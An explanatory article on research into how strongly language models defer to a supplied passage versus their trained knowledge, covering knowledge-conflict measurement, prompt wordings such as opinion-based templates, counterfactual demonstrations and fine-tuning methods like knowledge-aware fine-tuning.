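# Fine-tuning and prompting methods that set how strongly language models defer to context

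## What does it mean for a language model to defer to its context?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Its answer to a user's question can come from the context or from parametric knowledge. The context is the text before the question in the model's input, such as a passage from a search engine or a contract that the user has pasted in. Parametric knowledge is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The two usually lead to the same answer. When they don't, the model's answer has to follow one or the other, and developers have found several prompting and further training methods to influence which.

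Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, use an example that fits in one line. Ask a model for the capital of France, with no passage, and it answers Paris. That is its closed-book answer. Now put the sentence "The capital of France is London" before the same question. The context and the parametric knowledge imply different answers, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. Deference to context is how readily the model then answers London. It is a matter of degree: as Minder and colleagues note, earlier studies found models answering from the context on some questions and from parametric knowledge on others. (Passages can also contradict one another, and a model's parametric knowledge can contradict itself. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) treats these as separate kinds of conflict, and they matter less here.)

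The passage often arrives through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the question and inserts what it finds into the prompt. If the London sentence is in the collection, the model may well receive it. Developers can change how the model responds to the passage by fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples. They might train it on passages that each give a country a false capital, with that capital as the correct answer, and this changes the model's weights. A demonstration, which doesn't change the weights, is a worked example placed in the prompt before the real question about France. It might be a passage that makes Madrid the capital of Italy, followed by a question about Italy's capital and the answer "Madrid".

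### Four cases

Whether a designer should want deference depends on how the passage and the parametric knowledge stand to the truth.

Designers want a language model to defer to a correct passage when the model's parametric knowledge is out of date. In *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a passage that named Elon Musk as chief executive of Twitter and asked who held the post. The model answered Jack Dorsey, in line with training data from before the last quarter of 2021. Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) point out in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory* that retraining a large model every time a fact changes is prohibitively expensive, whereas a developer can put the new fact in the prompt, which works if the model uses it.

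The London passage, by contrast, is false, and the model's parametric knowledge is right. Someone who wants to know about France should get Paris, but someone who is proofreading the document and asks which city it names as the capital should get London. The right behaviour therefore depends on what the designer decides the answer is for.

A passage can also be irrelevant. Li and colleagues count a passage as relevant only if it logically entails an answer to the question. One of their questions asks how British art survived in Normandy, and the passage describes how Norman art survived in Britain, mainly as stonework and metalwork. The passage doesn't contain the answer, but the ordinary models in their comparison still replied with stonework or metalwork. Li and colleagues want a model to ignore such a passage and fall back on its parametric knowledge, whereas Zhou and colleagues want it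 to abstain. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the passage gives only Bill Gates's birthplace, and the question is whether he founded Microsoft. They count "I don't know" as correct and GPT-3.5's "yes" as an error, although "yes" is true. Each policy seems reasonable to me for a different kind of product. A general assistant that refused the Gates question would be tiresome, but a tool for checking what a file establishes should not fill the gaps from elsewhere.

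When the passage and the model's parametric knowledge agree, the model should give the shared answer. That answer doesn't show whether the model deferred to the passage, because either source would have produced it. The model may also give a different answer even when the two sources agree. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, replaced the answer in a passage with another name for the same thing, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter. At least 15% of the time, their model's answer matched neither name, though many of these misses were rewordings of the original answer. The shared answer can also be wrong, and if the passage and the training data contain the same error, changing how strongly the model defers won't correct it.

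### Why different uses call for different settings

Document analysis calls for strong deference, since the user is asking about the document. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, recommends telling the model to use only the documents provided rather than its general knowledge. Its sample tasks include reviewing a privacy policy and a report on a possible acquisition. But the right amount of deference can change from one question to the next. Minder and colleagues imagine a user who pastes in a newspaper opinion piece and asks for its main argument, which the model should take from the article. If the user then asks for criticisms of that argument, the model has to draw on knowledge from outside the article, because an opinion piece may present misleading claims as fact.

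Question answering over recent news also calls for strong deference, because the events happened after the model's training data ended. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) notes that whether a fact changes over time can affect which source a model should use. The designer of a news tool might want near-total deference on who won yesterday's election but less on facts that rarely change, such as capital cities. Even for news, strong deference can be a mistake, since a search can return an article that is more out of date than the training data.

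Open web search is harder because anyone can write a web page. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, note that a retrieval system may return online misinformation, deliberate disinformation or outdated data. They collected Reddit posts containing factual mistakes to test models on errors that people actually make. A designer wants the model to follow a retrieved passage only when the passage is more accurate than what the model learned in training, and no fixed level of deference achieves that.

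Developers make these choices in the prompt. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide to an older family of its models, offers two sample instructions. The first restricts the model to the supplied documents and has it decline when they lack the answer. The second has the model use the documents by default but lets it add its own knowledge where it is confident. Neither covers the London passage very well. The second lets the model add to a document but leaves open whether the model may overrule it.

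The same model can also defer too little on one task and too much on another. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) built several multiple-choice tasks around the same facts and, in a later revision, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on them. When the model had to rely only on the passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that contradicted its parametric knowledge than with one that agreed. When it had to ignore the passage and rely only on parametric knowledge, accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. Prompting strategies that increased reliance on the context helped on the first task and hurt on the second.

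### Context faithfulness and situated faithfulness

Researchers use "faithful" for two different goals. Context faithfulness means answering in line with the context, whether or not it is true. Zhou and colleagues pursue this goal and state that they assume the context is reliable. Situated faithfulness, a term from Huang and colleagues, means answering correctly whether the context is right or wrong, by trusting it only when warranted.

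| Case | Context-faithful answer | Situated-faithful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Passage right, parametric knowledge outdated | The passage's | The passage's |
| Passage false, parametric knowledge right | The passage's (London) | The closed-book answer (Paris) |
| Passage irrelevant | "I don't know" | Outside the definition |
| Passage and parametric knowledge agree | The shared answer | The shared answer |

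Irrelevant passages fall outside the definition of situated faithfulness because Huang and colleagues assume that every passage contains some answer, right or wrong. That leaves one row in which the two goals conflict, where context-faithfulness requires the model to answer London and situated faithfulness requires it to answer Paris.

This is awkward because the Twitter prompt and the London prompt have the same form. Each contains a short, confidently worded passage that contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, and no label marks which passage is true. Situated faithfulness, unlike context faithfulness, requires the model to tell them apart, so the model needs to estimate how reliable the passage and its own closed-book answer are. Evaluating situated faithfulness also takes more work. Huang and colleagues pair each question with a true and a false passage and average the accuracy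 on the two.

### How researchers measure deference

Experimenters need many conflicts between sources to see which one a model uses. Longpre and colleagues create them by entity substitution. Their software finds questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organization or location, then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with another entity, which in the standard version is a random one of the same type. In one passage, the United States declares war on Germany in April 1917. The software replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan", which becomes the expected answer to the question of whom the US fought in the First World War. The result is a counterfactual passage, one edited to support a false answer.

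The swaps are easy to make but somewhat rough. When the researchers graded a sample by hand, they found 84% of the standard substitutions fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages. The human reader picked out the expected answer 82% of the time with the substitutions and 91% of the time with the originals. Some apparent failures to defer may therefore be caused by flawed passages.

A conflict also requires that the model had an answer before it read the context. Zhou and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly closed-book. Longpre and colleagues used a weaker filter, keeping questions that the model answered correctly when given the unaltered passage, which it could have done by reading the answer there. Across OpenAI models from 0.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues found that larger models generally stuck to remembered answers less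 often on the filtered questions, but more often on the full set, because they had more answers to remember. Their filter left 121 questions for the smallest model and 2,773 for the largest.

Each answer on the surviving questions then goes into one of three bins: the remembered answer, the passage's answer, or something else. The memorization ratio uses two of them:

memorization ratio = remembered answers ÷ (remembered answers + passage answers)

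In an invented test of 100 questions, a model gives the passage's answer 60 times, the remembered answer 30 times, and neither 10 times. The ratio is 30/(30 + 60), or 33%. A lower ratio means more deference, and a completely context-faithful model scores zero. With a plain prompt and no demonstrations, Zhou and colleagues found a similar ratio of 35.2% for GPT-3.5, which gave the passage's answer in 59.0% of its replies and the remembered one in 32.1%.

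The calculation leaves out the 10 other answers. A model that gave 6 passage answers, 3 remembered ones and 91 nonsensical ones would also score 33%. Longpre and colleagues tested a model that can only copy a span of text from the passage. Its ratio was negligible, as expected, but at least 15% of its answers were neither the original nor the substitute. The researchers also read 40 such answers from their main model, which writes its answers freely. Nearly half (47.5%) were invented and appeared nowhere in the passage, such as "the oiled bird" for the meaning of "El Pollo Loco". Another 20% were the remembered answer or the passage's answer in slightly different words, which strict matching had rejected.

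A low ratio can also mean that the model had little to remember. In Longpre and colleagues' main test, before they trained the model to rely more on passages, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in that set. The 1.5% is therefore not evidence of pure deference. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) gives the same warning about the lowest scores, where the model may never have known the original answer.

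How often a model defers to a false passage also depends on the passage's wording. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier results. In one, models kept the remembered answer 47% of the time after entity substitution. In the other, models followed the passage 96% of the time when given fluent counter-evidence. The experiments used different models, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

 

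The comparison within a single model is cleaner. Sun and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 scored 33.7% against plausible contradictions and 71.8% against implausible ones on the task that required parametric knowledge alone.

Finally, the ratio does not reflect whether the passage was true. Entity substitution makes nearly every passage false, yet researchers use the result to predict how a model will treat a true update, which assumes that it handles both alike. A score of 33% would be a fault on the Twitter question but might be too low on the London question. Longpre and colleagues encountered this problem when they swapped in absurd answers, such as a person's name in place of a date. When text replaced a number, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data. They suggest that this behavior may partly protect against misinformation,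 though elsewhere in the paper they treat a high ratio as the problem to fix.

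## Can a prompt alone make a model follow the passage it is given?

Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to change how strongly a model defers to its context. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it also works on commercial models whose weights aren't public. Zhou and colleagues tested this approach early and thoroughly in 2023, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (the GPT-3.5 model from the Twitter example) and Meta's much smaller Llama-2-7B-chat. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact figures are out of date. But later researchers have kept using their prompts as a baseline, and the experiments are detailed enough to separate the effect of rewording a question from the effect of adding examples.

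### Four wordings of one question

One test passage describes the halftime show at the 2017 Super Bowl. Lady Gaga headlined it, but Zhou and colleagues used entity substitution to replace her name with "Bosco". They tested four ways of asking who performed.

| Template | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Base | The passage, then the plain question |
| Attributed | The passage, then the question ending "based on the given text?" |
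| Instruction-based | An instruction, then the passage and the plain question |
| Opinion-based | Bob said, "[the passage]", then the question ending "in Bob's opinion?" |

Automatic prompt engineering produced the instruction. In this method, a language model sees a few inputs with the desired outputs and proposes instructions that might produce them, and software keeps the one that scores best on a separate set of questions. The inputs were counterfactual passages, so the search should have favoured wordings that make a model follow a false passage. The winning instruction was surprisingly bland: "read the given information and answer the corresponding question." It doesn't mention what the model already knows, or what to do if the passage contradicts it.

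Zhou and colleagues give a more deliberate rationale for the opinion-based template, drawn from how people answer questions. People can often answer a factual question from memory without looking at the text, because such questions usually have one correct answer. Opinions differ, so anyone who wants to report Bob's opinion has to read what Bob said. If language models behave similarly, asking for an opinion should make them attend more to the passage. It should also make them more likely to report that the passage lacks an answer, since nobody can work out Bob's view on a subject he never mentioned.

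The experiments test whether the template works, but not this explanation of why. The template adds a speaker, quotation marks and the word "opinion" at once, and Zhou and colleagues compare it only with the other complete templates. A more direct test would use the question "What did Bob say?" without mentioning opinions. If that lowered the memorization ratio just as much, the difference between facts and opinions would explain little of the effect.

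Another, simpler explanation is that the template changes the question. The true answer to "Who performed the halftime show?" is Lady Gaga, whatever the passage claims, but adding "in Bob's opinion" makes the true answer Bosco, because Bob has just said so. A model could answer both questions correctly without treating the passage as evidence about the real event. This makes no difference for document analysis, but someone who asks a news assistant who runs Twitter wants to know who actually runs it.

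This simpler explanation is probably incomplete too, because the attributed template also restricts the question to the text but had a smaller effect than the opinion-based template on both models.

### What the wording achieved

The main test used Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries paired with Wikipedia passages. These are the memorization ratios for text-davinci-003, where lower means more deference:

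| Prompt | No demonstrations | Factual demonstrations | Counterfactual demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.2% | 53.3% | 7.0% |
| Attributed | 16.6% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| Instruction-based | 17.7% | 40.8% | 6.8% |
| Opinion-based | 11.0% | 32.1% | 3.9% |
| Opinion plus instruction | 9.1% | 29.3% | 3.0% |

Rewording the prompt, without adding any demonstrations, cut the ratio by about three quarters. Only a small part of this drop came from more answers matching neither source, an increase that a falling ratio can hide, as the last section showed. With the combined prompt, the share of replies containing the passage's answer rose from 59.0% to 79.1%, while the share containing the remembered answer fell from 32.1% to 7.9%. Llama-2's ratio fell similarly, from 44.6% to 15.1%.

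The combined prompt also gave lower ratios than the other templates at all four sizes of OpenAI model that Zhou and colleagues tested, from 0.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. The smaller models didn't produce meaningful instructions, so the researchers gave them the instruction text-davinci-003 had generated.

A prompt's wording can also push a model away from following the passage. One prompt in *FutureBench* (2026) ranks the model's own knowledge above the passage and describes a contradicting passage as probably wrong.

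### Why false examples work and true ones can backfire

The right-hand column of the table shows the effect of counterfactual demonstrations, in which the passage contains a false fact and the answer repeats it, as in the earlier example where Madrid was given as the capital of Italy.

For each test question, Zhou and colleagues chose examples from a training set of counterfactual passages made from the same dataset. They used a smaller language model to convert the test question and every training example into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picked the examples whose numbers were closest to the question's. The prompt held up to 16 examples, or fewer if 16 would not fit within the model's input limit.

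With these examples and the plain base prompt, the ratio fell to 7.0%, slightly below the best result from wording alone. Adding the opinion and instruction templates lowered it to 3.0%, so wording made a difference of only four percentage points once the model had seen the examples.

Factual demonstrations, which used the same kind of passage with its true answer left in place, raised the ratio from 35.2% to 53.3% with the base prompt. A model that already knows the 16 answers can reproduce them from parametric knowledge, so the examples give it no reason to read the passages. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this shortcut is especially easy to pick up on Natural Questions, because its Wikipedia passages consist mainly of facts about the world. Counterfactual demonstrations rule it out, because a model that answered from parametric knowledge would get them wrong.

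That explanation fits text-davinci-003's results on Natural Questions, but factual demonstrations weren't always harmful. On the same dataset, they lowered Llama-2's ratio slightly, from 44.6% to 41.1%. Factual demonstrations can apparently teach a model to ignore the passage, but this depends on the model and the task.

The 3.0% figure may also be hard to reproduce in practice, because the demonstrations came from the same dataset as the test questions and the same software had planted the false answers in both. The model saw up to 16 examples of one kind of edit before being tested on another example of the same kind. A developer whose users paste in contracts or news stories will rarely have labelled conflicts that closely resemble the next one. Every demonstration also showed the model following the passage, although demonstrations could in principle teach it to obey an instruction about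 when to ignore the context.

### A task on which wording hardly helped

Zhou and colleagues ran the same comparison on relation extraction, where the model reads a sentence that mentions two entities, such as a person and a city, and picks the relation between them from a list. To create a conflict, they put two entities with a known relation into a sentence that expresses a different one. For example, if the model has learned that a politician was born in Chicago, the new sentence might say the politician died there, and a context-faithful model should choose "died in".

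Changing the prompt's wording only modestly lowered text-davinci-003's ratio, from 22.5% to 15.9%. It hardly worked on Llama-2, whose ratio started at 81.6%, rose slightly to 83.5% with the attributed template, and fell only to 72.8% with the combined prompt. Adding counterfactual demonstrations to the base prompt cut Llama-2's ratio to 16.2%, and with those demonstrations, changing the wording moved it by no more than a point.

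Llama-2's improvement seems to have come mostly from the false content of the counterfactual demonstrations, since factual demonstrations also show how the task works but left the ratio at 69.4%. Even with counterfactual demonstrations and the base prompt, the model was not good at extracting relations. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly asserted relations, was only 38.9%.

These results suggest that rewording helps when a model can already find the answer in the passage but tends to give the remembered one instead. The small model had more trouble with the task itself, and mentioning Bob didn't fix that.

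### Getting a model to say that the passage has no answer

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the prompts make a model abstain when the passage is irrelevant. They used RealTime QA, a set of multiple-choice questions about recent news, each paired with documents from a web search. The search often returned documents that didn't contain the answer. One question was about the African country from which the runner Mo Farah was trafficked to the UK, but the retrieved text was a short biography of a campaigner on gas policy. The researchers added "I don't know" to the choices and marked it as correct when the documents didn't contain the answer. Of the 113 test questions, 63 were answerable from the documents and 50 were not.

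With the base prompt, text-davinci-003 was right on 30.6% of the unanswerable questions. The opinion-based prompt raised this to 83.3%, and the combined prompt to 87.8%. The model still got every answerable question right with every prompt. The test is small, though, and the whole improvement amounts to about 28 questions.

Used alone, the instruction-based prompt raised accuracy on unanswerable questions to 81.6%, almost as high as the opinion-based prompt. The meaning of the instruction can't easily explain this gain. For this dataset, the software had chosen "answer a question based on the provided input-output pairs," which doesn't mention documents or abstaining, and the prompt in this version of the test contained no input-output pairs. Perhaps almost any formal instruction made this model more careful, in which case the reasoning behind "in Bob's opinion" may account for less of the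 opinion-based prompt's improvement than it appears to.

Without demonstrations, Llama-2 got 88.7% of the answerable questions right but only 14.3% of the unanswerable ones. Three demonstrations raised accuracy on the unanswerable questions to 69.4% but lowered it on the answerable ones to 56.5%. Adding the combined prompt moved these figures to 91.8% and 43.5%, respectively. Overall accuracy rose only from 62.2% to 64.9% with this prompt, because the model was mostly saying "I don't know" more often, whether or not the documents held the answer.

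Zhou and colleagues found a similar limit in the smaller OpenAI models. They compared the probability each model gave to "I don't know" with whether the question was unanswerable. On this measure, the opinion-based prompt did no better than the base prompt for these models, and sometimes did worse. They suspect that the smaller models have weak reading comprehension and low confidence on many questions, and that the opinion wording turns their correct but uncertain answers into "I don't know".

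### When the prompt changes the form of the answer

Zhou and colleagues also reran the Natural Questions test with the original, unedited passages to check whether the prompts made the model handle ordinary text badly. Neither the opinion-based wording nor the counterfactual demonstrations lowered accuracy much. With no demonstrations, 92.1% of replies to the base prompt contained the right answer, compared with 91.3% for the opinion-based prompt and 90.5% for the combined one. With counterfactual demonstrations, the figures were all between 92% and 94%.

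The check covers only the easiest case, in which the passage and the model's parametric knowledge agree, so a model that defers strongly to the passage would score the same as one that relies on its own knowledge. It doesn't test what happens when a user's passage is wrong. The main experiment does, but Zhou and colleagues count each "Bosco" answer as a success, even though the model has accepted a false statement.

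Zhou and colleagues also report exact match, which counts a reply as correct only if it gives the expected answer and nothing else, ignoring small differences such as punctuation. If the expected answer is "Lady Gaga", the reply "The show was headlined by Lady Gaga" fails. On the unedited passages, exact match rose from 11.1% with the base prompt to 57.2% with the combined prompt, while the share of replies that contained the right answer fell slightly. Deference can't explain that rise, because there was no conflict in these passages. The combined prompt had made the model reply with just a name instead of a sentence.

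With the counterfactual passages, adding the instruction to the opinion-based prompt also nearly doubled exact match, from 24.9% to 48.6%, but the share of replies that contained the passage's answer stayed at about 79%. Exact match alone would therefore overstate how much the instruction improved the model's faithfulness to the passage.

This problem affects the memorization ratio less because Zhou and colleagues count an answer wherever it appears in the reply. It still affects the ratio somewhat, since a long reply that mentions both Lady Gaga and Bosco counts as both a remembered answer and a passage answer, and shorter replies will mention both less often. But shortening a reply can only remove mentions, so it can't explain why more replies contained the passage's answer under the reworded prompts. At least that part of the improvement looks real.

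In a more recent experiment, Canedo (2026) ran into a form of the problem that he or she couldn't fix. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The context was a list of facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores statements such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". A strict prompt told the model to use only the facts provided, and a permissive prompt let it add its own knowledge. Canedo scored the answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct ones.

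When the prompt contained no facts, the models scored 0.035 under the strict instruction, compared with 0.299 when the prompt let them answer from what they knew. A rephrased version of the strict instruction lowered the score to 0.019. So these newer models largely stopped using their parametric knowledge when the prompt ruled it out.

The strict prompt's effect when the facts are present and correct matters more in practice, but Canedo did not measure it reliably. The strict prompt required a line beginning "Answer:", followed by the supporting facts. The permissive prompt set no format, and the models usually replied in ordinary prose. Canedo's scoring software looked for the "Answer:" line and, if it was missing, used a fallback method to read the free text. The strict prompt appeared to lower the score by 0.045 with the fallback on and to raise it by 0.039 with the fallback off. Both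 differences were statistically significant, and both came from the same stored replies.

The fallback had recovered 76 replies, all from the permissive prompt. More data wouldn't help, because the prompt determines the format of the answer, and the format determines how well the software can read it. Canedo therefore doesn't report how much the instruction lowers the score. He argues that a fair comparison needs scoring software that reads both formats equally well, and a permissive prompt that asks for the same layout as the strict one. It would also have to test the demand for supporting facts separately, because layout alone can affect accuracy. In another experiment, asking for the supporting facts before the answer lowered the score by 0.021.

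Canedo had already retracted one finding for a related reason. His first comparison used the strict prompt when the facts were present and a looser prompt when they were absent, and this difference made supplying the facts look harmful. On questions that required four linked facts, supplying them seemed to lower the score by 0.338. When he used the strict prompt in both conditions, supplying them seemed to raise the score by 0.147, although with only 12 such questions that result was not statistically significant.

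### Later tests of the same idea

Zhou and colleagues left out questions that require the model to combine several facts. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes such questions and tests Zhou and colleagues' prompts on a newer model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts serve as a baseline for the method the paper proposes, which is to increase deference by suppressing certain layers inside the network.

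Three of their test sets contain counterfactual passages. Questions in the first require a single fact, those in the second require the model to chain facts together (multi-hop), and the third contains several conflicts at once. Six other sets pair true passages with questions that the model answered wrongly on its own. To find these conflicts, the researchers asked the model each question repeatedly without a passage, kept those it usually answered the same way, and had two other language models check that this answer contradicted the passage. The last row of the table is the equally weighted average of those six sets.

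| Test set | Passage answers, plain prompt | Passage answers, opinion plus instruction | Ratio, plain prompt | Ratio, opinion plus instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False passage, single fact | 26.2% | 66.2% | 59.5% | 17.1% |
| False passage, multi-hop | 14.9% | 16.8% | 62.7% | 50.6% |
| False passage, several conflicts | 4.5% | 11.6% | 75.1% | 52.0% |
| True passage, model wrong | 63.4% | 55.6% | 14.9% | 12.8% |

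On single facts, the combined prompt worked about as well as it had in 2023. On multi-hop questions, the ratio fell by 12 points, but the model gave the passage's answer only 2 points more often. The prompt discouraged the remembered answer without helping the model work out the new one. A model of this size can do the task, since several fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model gave the passage's answer on roughly 60% of the multi-hop questions.

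The bottom row is more worrying because it covers the Twitter case, where deference is most useful because the passage is right and the model is wrong. The combined prompt reduced correct answers on all six datasets, by amounts ranging from about 1 point to more than 14. On average, correct answers fell by nearly 8 points and remembered answers by only 3, so the memorization ratio alone would have shown a small improvement. Huang, Liu and colleagues don't establish what replaced the lost answers. The model may have abstained, made something up, or given the right answer in words that the scoring software didn't recognize.

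The attributed template had a milder effect, raising the share of correct answers by about 2 points on the Natural Questions set and lowering it by 0.6 to 4.2 points on the other five sets.

Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) partially retested the abstention result on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Know Or Not*. Their test used question-and-answer material on Singapore government policy, covering immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving. For each question, they removed the entry that contained the answer and let the model see other entries from the same material, so the right response was to decline. When a search supplied the five most similar entries, the model abstained on 38.4% of questions with the opinion-based prompt and 40.2% with a basic prompt, which instructed it to cite its sources and to point out when it found nothing relevant. It abstained on 60.7% with a conservative prompt, which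 instructed it to rely strictly on the supplied text and to abstain explicitly when the information was missing.

This baseline was harder to beat than Zhou and colleagues' base prompt, which hadn't mentioned missing information. Their test had also offered "I don't know" as a choice, whereas GPT-4o had to decline without being given that option. Still, the opinion wording did no better here than a plain request, and a direct instruction to abstain did much better than either. Abstaining would usually have been safer. When GPT-4o did answer under the opinion-based prompt with those five entries, Foo and colleagues judged only 26% of its answers to be even partly correct.

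Direct instructions also have drawbacks. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested one on six openly available models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The instruction was to use only evidence that applies to the exact entity, time and conditions in the question, not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge, and to choose "insufficient information" if the evidence was missing or contradictory. Some passages were true but didn't answer the question. For example, a question might ask for California's minimum wage at the start of 2015 when the passage gives the figure for 2016.

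On passages like that one, the instruction mostly worked as intended. Wang and colleagues looked at questions that each model could answer correctly closed-book. The models gave the passage's irrelevant figure 29.3% of the time without the instruction and 15.1% with it. Abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, but correct answers, which had to come from parametric knowledge, fell from 56.8% to 7.0%. As with the Bill Gates question, whether that is an improvement depends on what the tool is for.

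The instruction also lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% even when the passage was correct and directly relevant. Abstentions hardly changed, and most of the drop came from models choosing wrong options, some of which the passage never mentioned. The two smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family accounted for much of the fall, while the largest Qwen3 model and Google's Gemma stayed at about 99%. The models had to answer with a single letter without reasoning first, and they might have done better if the test had let them reason.

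The results were least predictable when the passage was false. The instruction forbade the models to correct the evidence, so they should have given the passage's answer, but on average they gave it slightly less often than before (69.4%, down from 75.4%). The effect also differed between models. Gemma's rate rose from 77.9% to 93.5%, while the smallest Qwen3 model's fell from 63.7% to 43.3%. A developer would have had to test a particular model to know whether the instruction would make it more or less deferential.

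## How does fine-tuning on counterfactual and irrelevant passages work?

Fine-tuning affects all of a model's later answers, whereas a prompt has to be supplied with each question. The simplest method is to train the model on counterfactual passages, using the false answer in each passage as the target.

In 2021, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned question-answering models on counterfactual passages, after tracing part of the models' reliance on memory to the passages they usually train on. Developers usually pair each training question with the passage a search system ranks highest, which may not contain the answer. The model can still answer correctly from memory, so training rewards recall. When the researchers trained Google's T5 model on lower-ranked passages, which contained the answer less often, it gave more remembered answers when a passage later contradicted its memory. Training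 only on passages known to contain the answer made it give fewer, but collecting such passages is expensive.

Their less resource-intensive remedy kept the retrieved passages. Whenever a passage contained the answer, they added a copy that replaced the answer with another entity, and made that entity the correct answer. The copies enlarged the training set by about a quarter.

| Test questions | Memorization ratio on conflicts | Exact match on unedited passages |
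|---|---|---|
| Questions from the training set | 29.5% → 2.6% | 70.9% → 64.9% |
| New questions, answers seen in training | 27.1% → 1.9% | 62.7% → 64.2% |
| New questions, answers not seen in training | 1.5% → 0.0% | 32.9% → 40.0% |
| Questions about news articles | 9.3% → 0.6% | 21.4% → 25.8% |

After fine-tuning, the model almost never gave remembered answers to the conflict questions. Its accuracy on ordinary passages also rose where the answers were unfamiliar, presumably because it relied more on the passage when it couldn't recall the answer. Accuracy fell by 6 points on the training questions, where recall had helped. As with counterfactual demonstrations, the same software planted the false answers in both the training and test passages, so the near-zero ratios may not hold for other kinds of conflict.

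One remaining problem with this recipe is that its training set still pairs retrieved passages that lack an answer with the true answer, which to some extent trains the model to ignore the passage.

### A priority order for two sources

Li and colleagues dealt with both kinds of passage in 2022. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning (KAFT), trains a model to follow an order of priority:

relevant context > parametric knowledge > irrelevant context

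If the passage entails an answer, the model should give that answer, even when it would give a different one without the passage. Otherwise, it should answer as if the passage weren't there. Li and colleagues express this as two training targets. Let M be the original model, M′ the fine-tuned model, q the question, c the passage and a the answer that the passage supports. The plus sign means putting the passage and the question together in the input.

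- M′(c + q) = a, when the passage entails an answer
- M′(c + q) = M(q), when it doesn't

M(q) is the original model's closed-book answer. The input has no label indicating which rule applies, so the model has to infer the rule from the passage and the question. Li and colleagues also train the model to add a short tag after each answer, such as "(from context)" or "(irrelevant context)", which shows how it classified the passage.

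When a passage is irrelevant, the training target is M(q), the model's own closed-book answer, even if that answer is wrong. This teaches the model only that the passage should make no difference. Using the true answer instead would also teach the model to answer without support from the passage when it doesn't already know the answer. For example, suppose a model doesn't know where officials met to dissolve the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and it gets a passage about Norman art. Training it to answer "Hungary" would reward an answer that neither the passage nor the model's own knowledge supports, so the model could only memorize the fact or get better at guessing.

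Other research gives a further reason to avoid unfamiliar answers. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that a model trained on closed-book questions learned new facts much more slowly than facts it already knew, and became more prone to making things up once it had learned them. The experiments didn't involve passages, so they are relevant to the choice of answer but not to how a model treats its context.

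The drawback is that every model needs its own dataset. T5 and Google's larger PaLM models give different closed-book answers, so a training set built from T5's answers would give PaLM the wrong targets. Li and colleagues therefore put the questions to each model before fine-tuning it. Their prompts included example questions that the model could answer. For most of the models, the prompts also included questions that the model couldn't answer, with "I don't know" or a question mark as the answer, which encouraged it to abstain when it had no answer. The researchers recorded each abstention as "unsure" and used that as the target for the question.

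Training a model on its own answers could also entrench its mistakes, but the sampling weights reduce this risk. When Li and colleagues paired a question from SQuAD 2.0, one of their source datasets, with a randomly chosen passage, they gave a weight of 0.33 to cases where the original model was right, 0.03 to cases where it was wrong and 0.02 to cases where it abstained. Most of these examples therefore trained the model to keep a correct answer when given an irrelevant passage.

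Li and colleagues propose, but didn't test, a way to avoid building separate datasets. At each training step with an irrelevant passage, the software would run the current model once with the passage and once without, then push the first answer towards the second. This requires an extra run at each of these steps. The target would also come from the partly trained model instead of the original, so it could drift during training.

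### Building the training set

KAFT uses four public datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about paragraphs, including some that people have marked as unanswerable from the paragraph. T-REx has factual statements with one entity blanked out. QASC has multiple-choice questions that require two facts, and TriviaQA pairs trivia questions with retrieved documents.

Li and colleagues needed relevant passages that entail an answer. SQuAD 2.0 already has human labels for this. For T-REx, they mixed the statement containing the answer with unrelated statements and shuffled them, so the model had to find the right one. For QASC, they added one of the two key facts to a set of retrieved statements, having found that these often included the key facts or equivalents.

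The researchers had the most trouble with TriviaQA. They searched each document for the answer string, but many documents that contained it didn't support the answer. For instance, a document can contain several mentions of Hungary but nothing about the end of the Warsaw Pact. The researchers added a filter that compared the words in the document with those in the question, and another that used an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another.

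Irrelevant passages can be easy or hard to tell apart from relevant ones. An easy one is a random passage from the same dataset, usually on another subject. A hard one covers the same topic as the question, and perhaps the same people or places, but doesn't contain the answer. In SQuAD 2.0, human labels identify the hard passages. For TriviaQA, the researchers kept retrieved documents that contained none of the listed phrasings of the answer. Hard passages probably matter more in practice, because a search engine tends to return related passages that don't contain the answer, and Li and colleagues found that passages on the same general topic were especially likely to mislead models.

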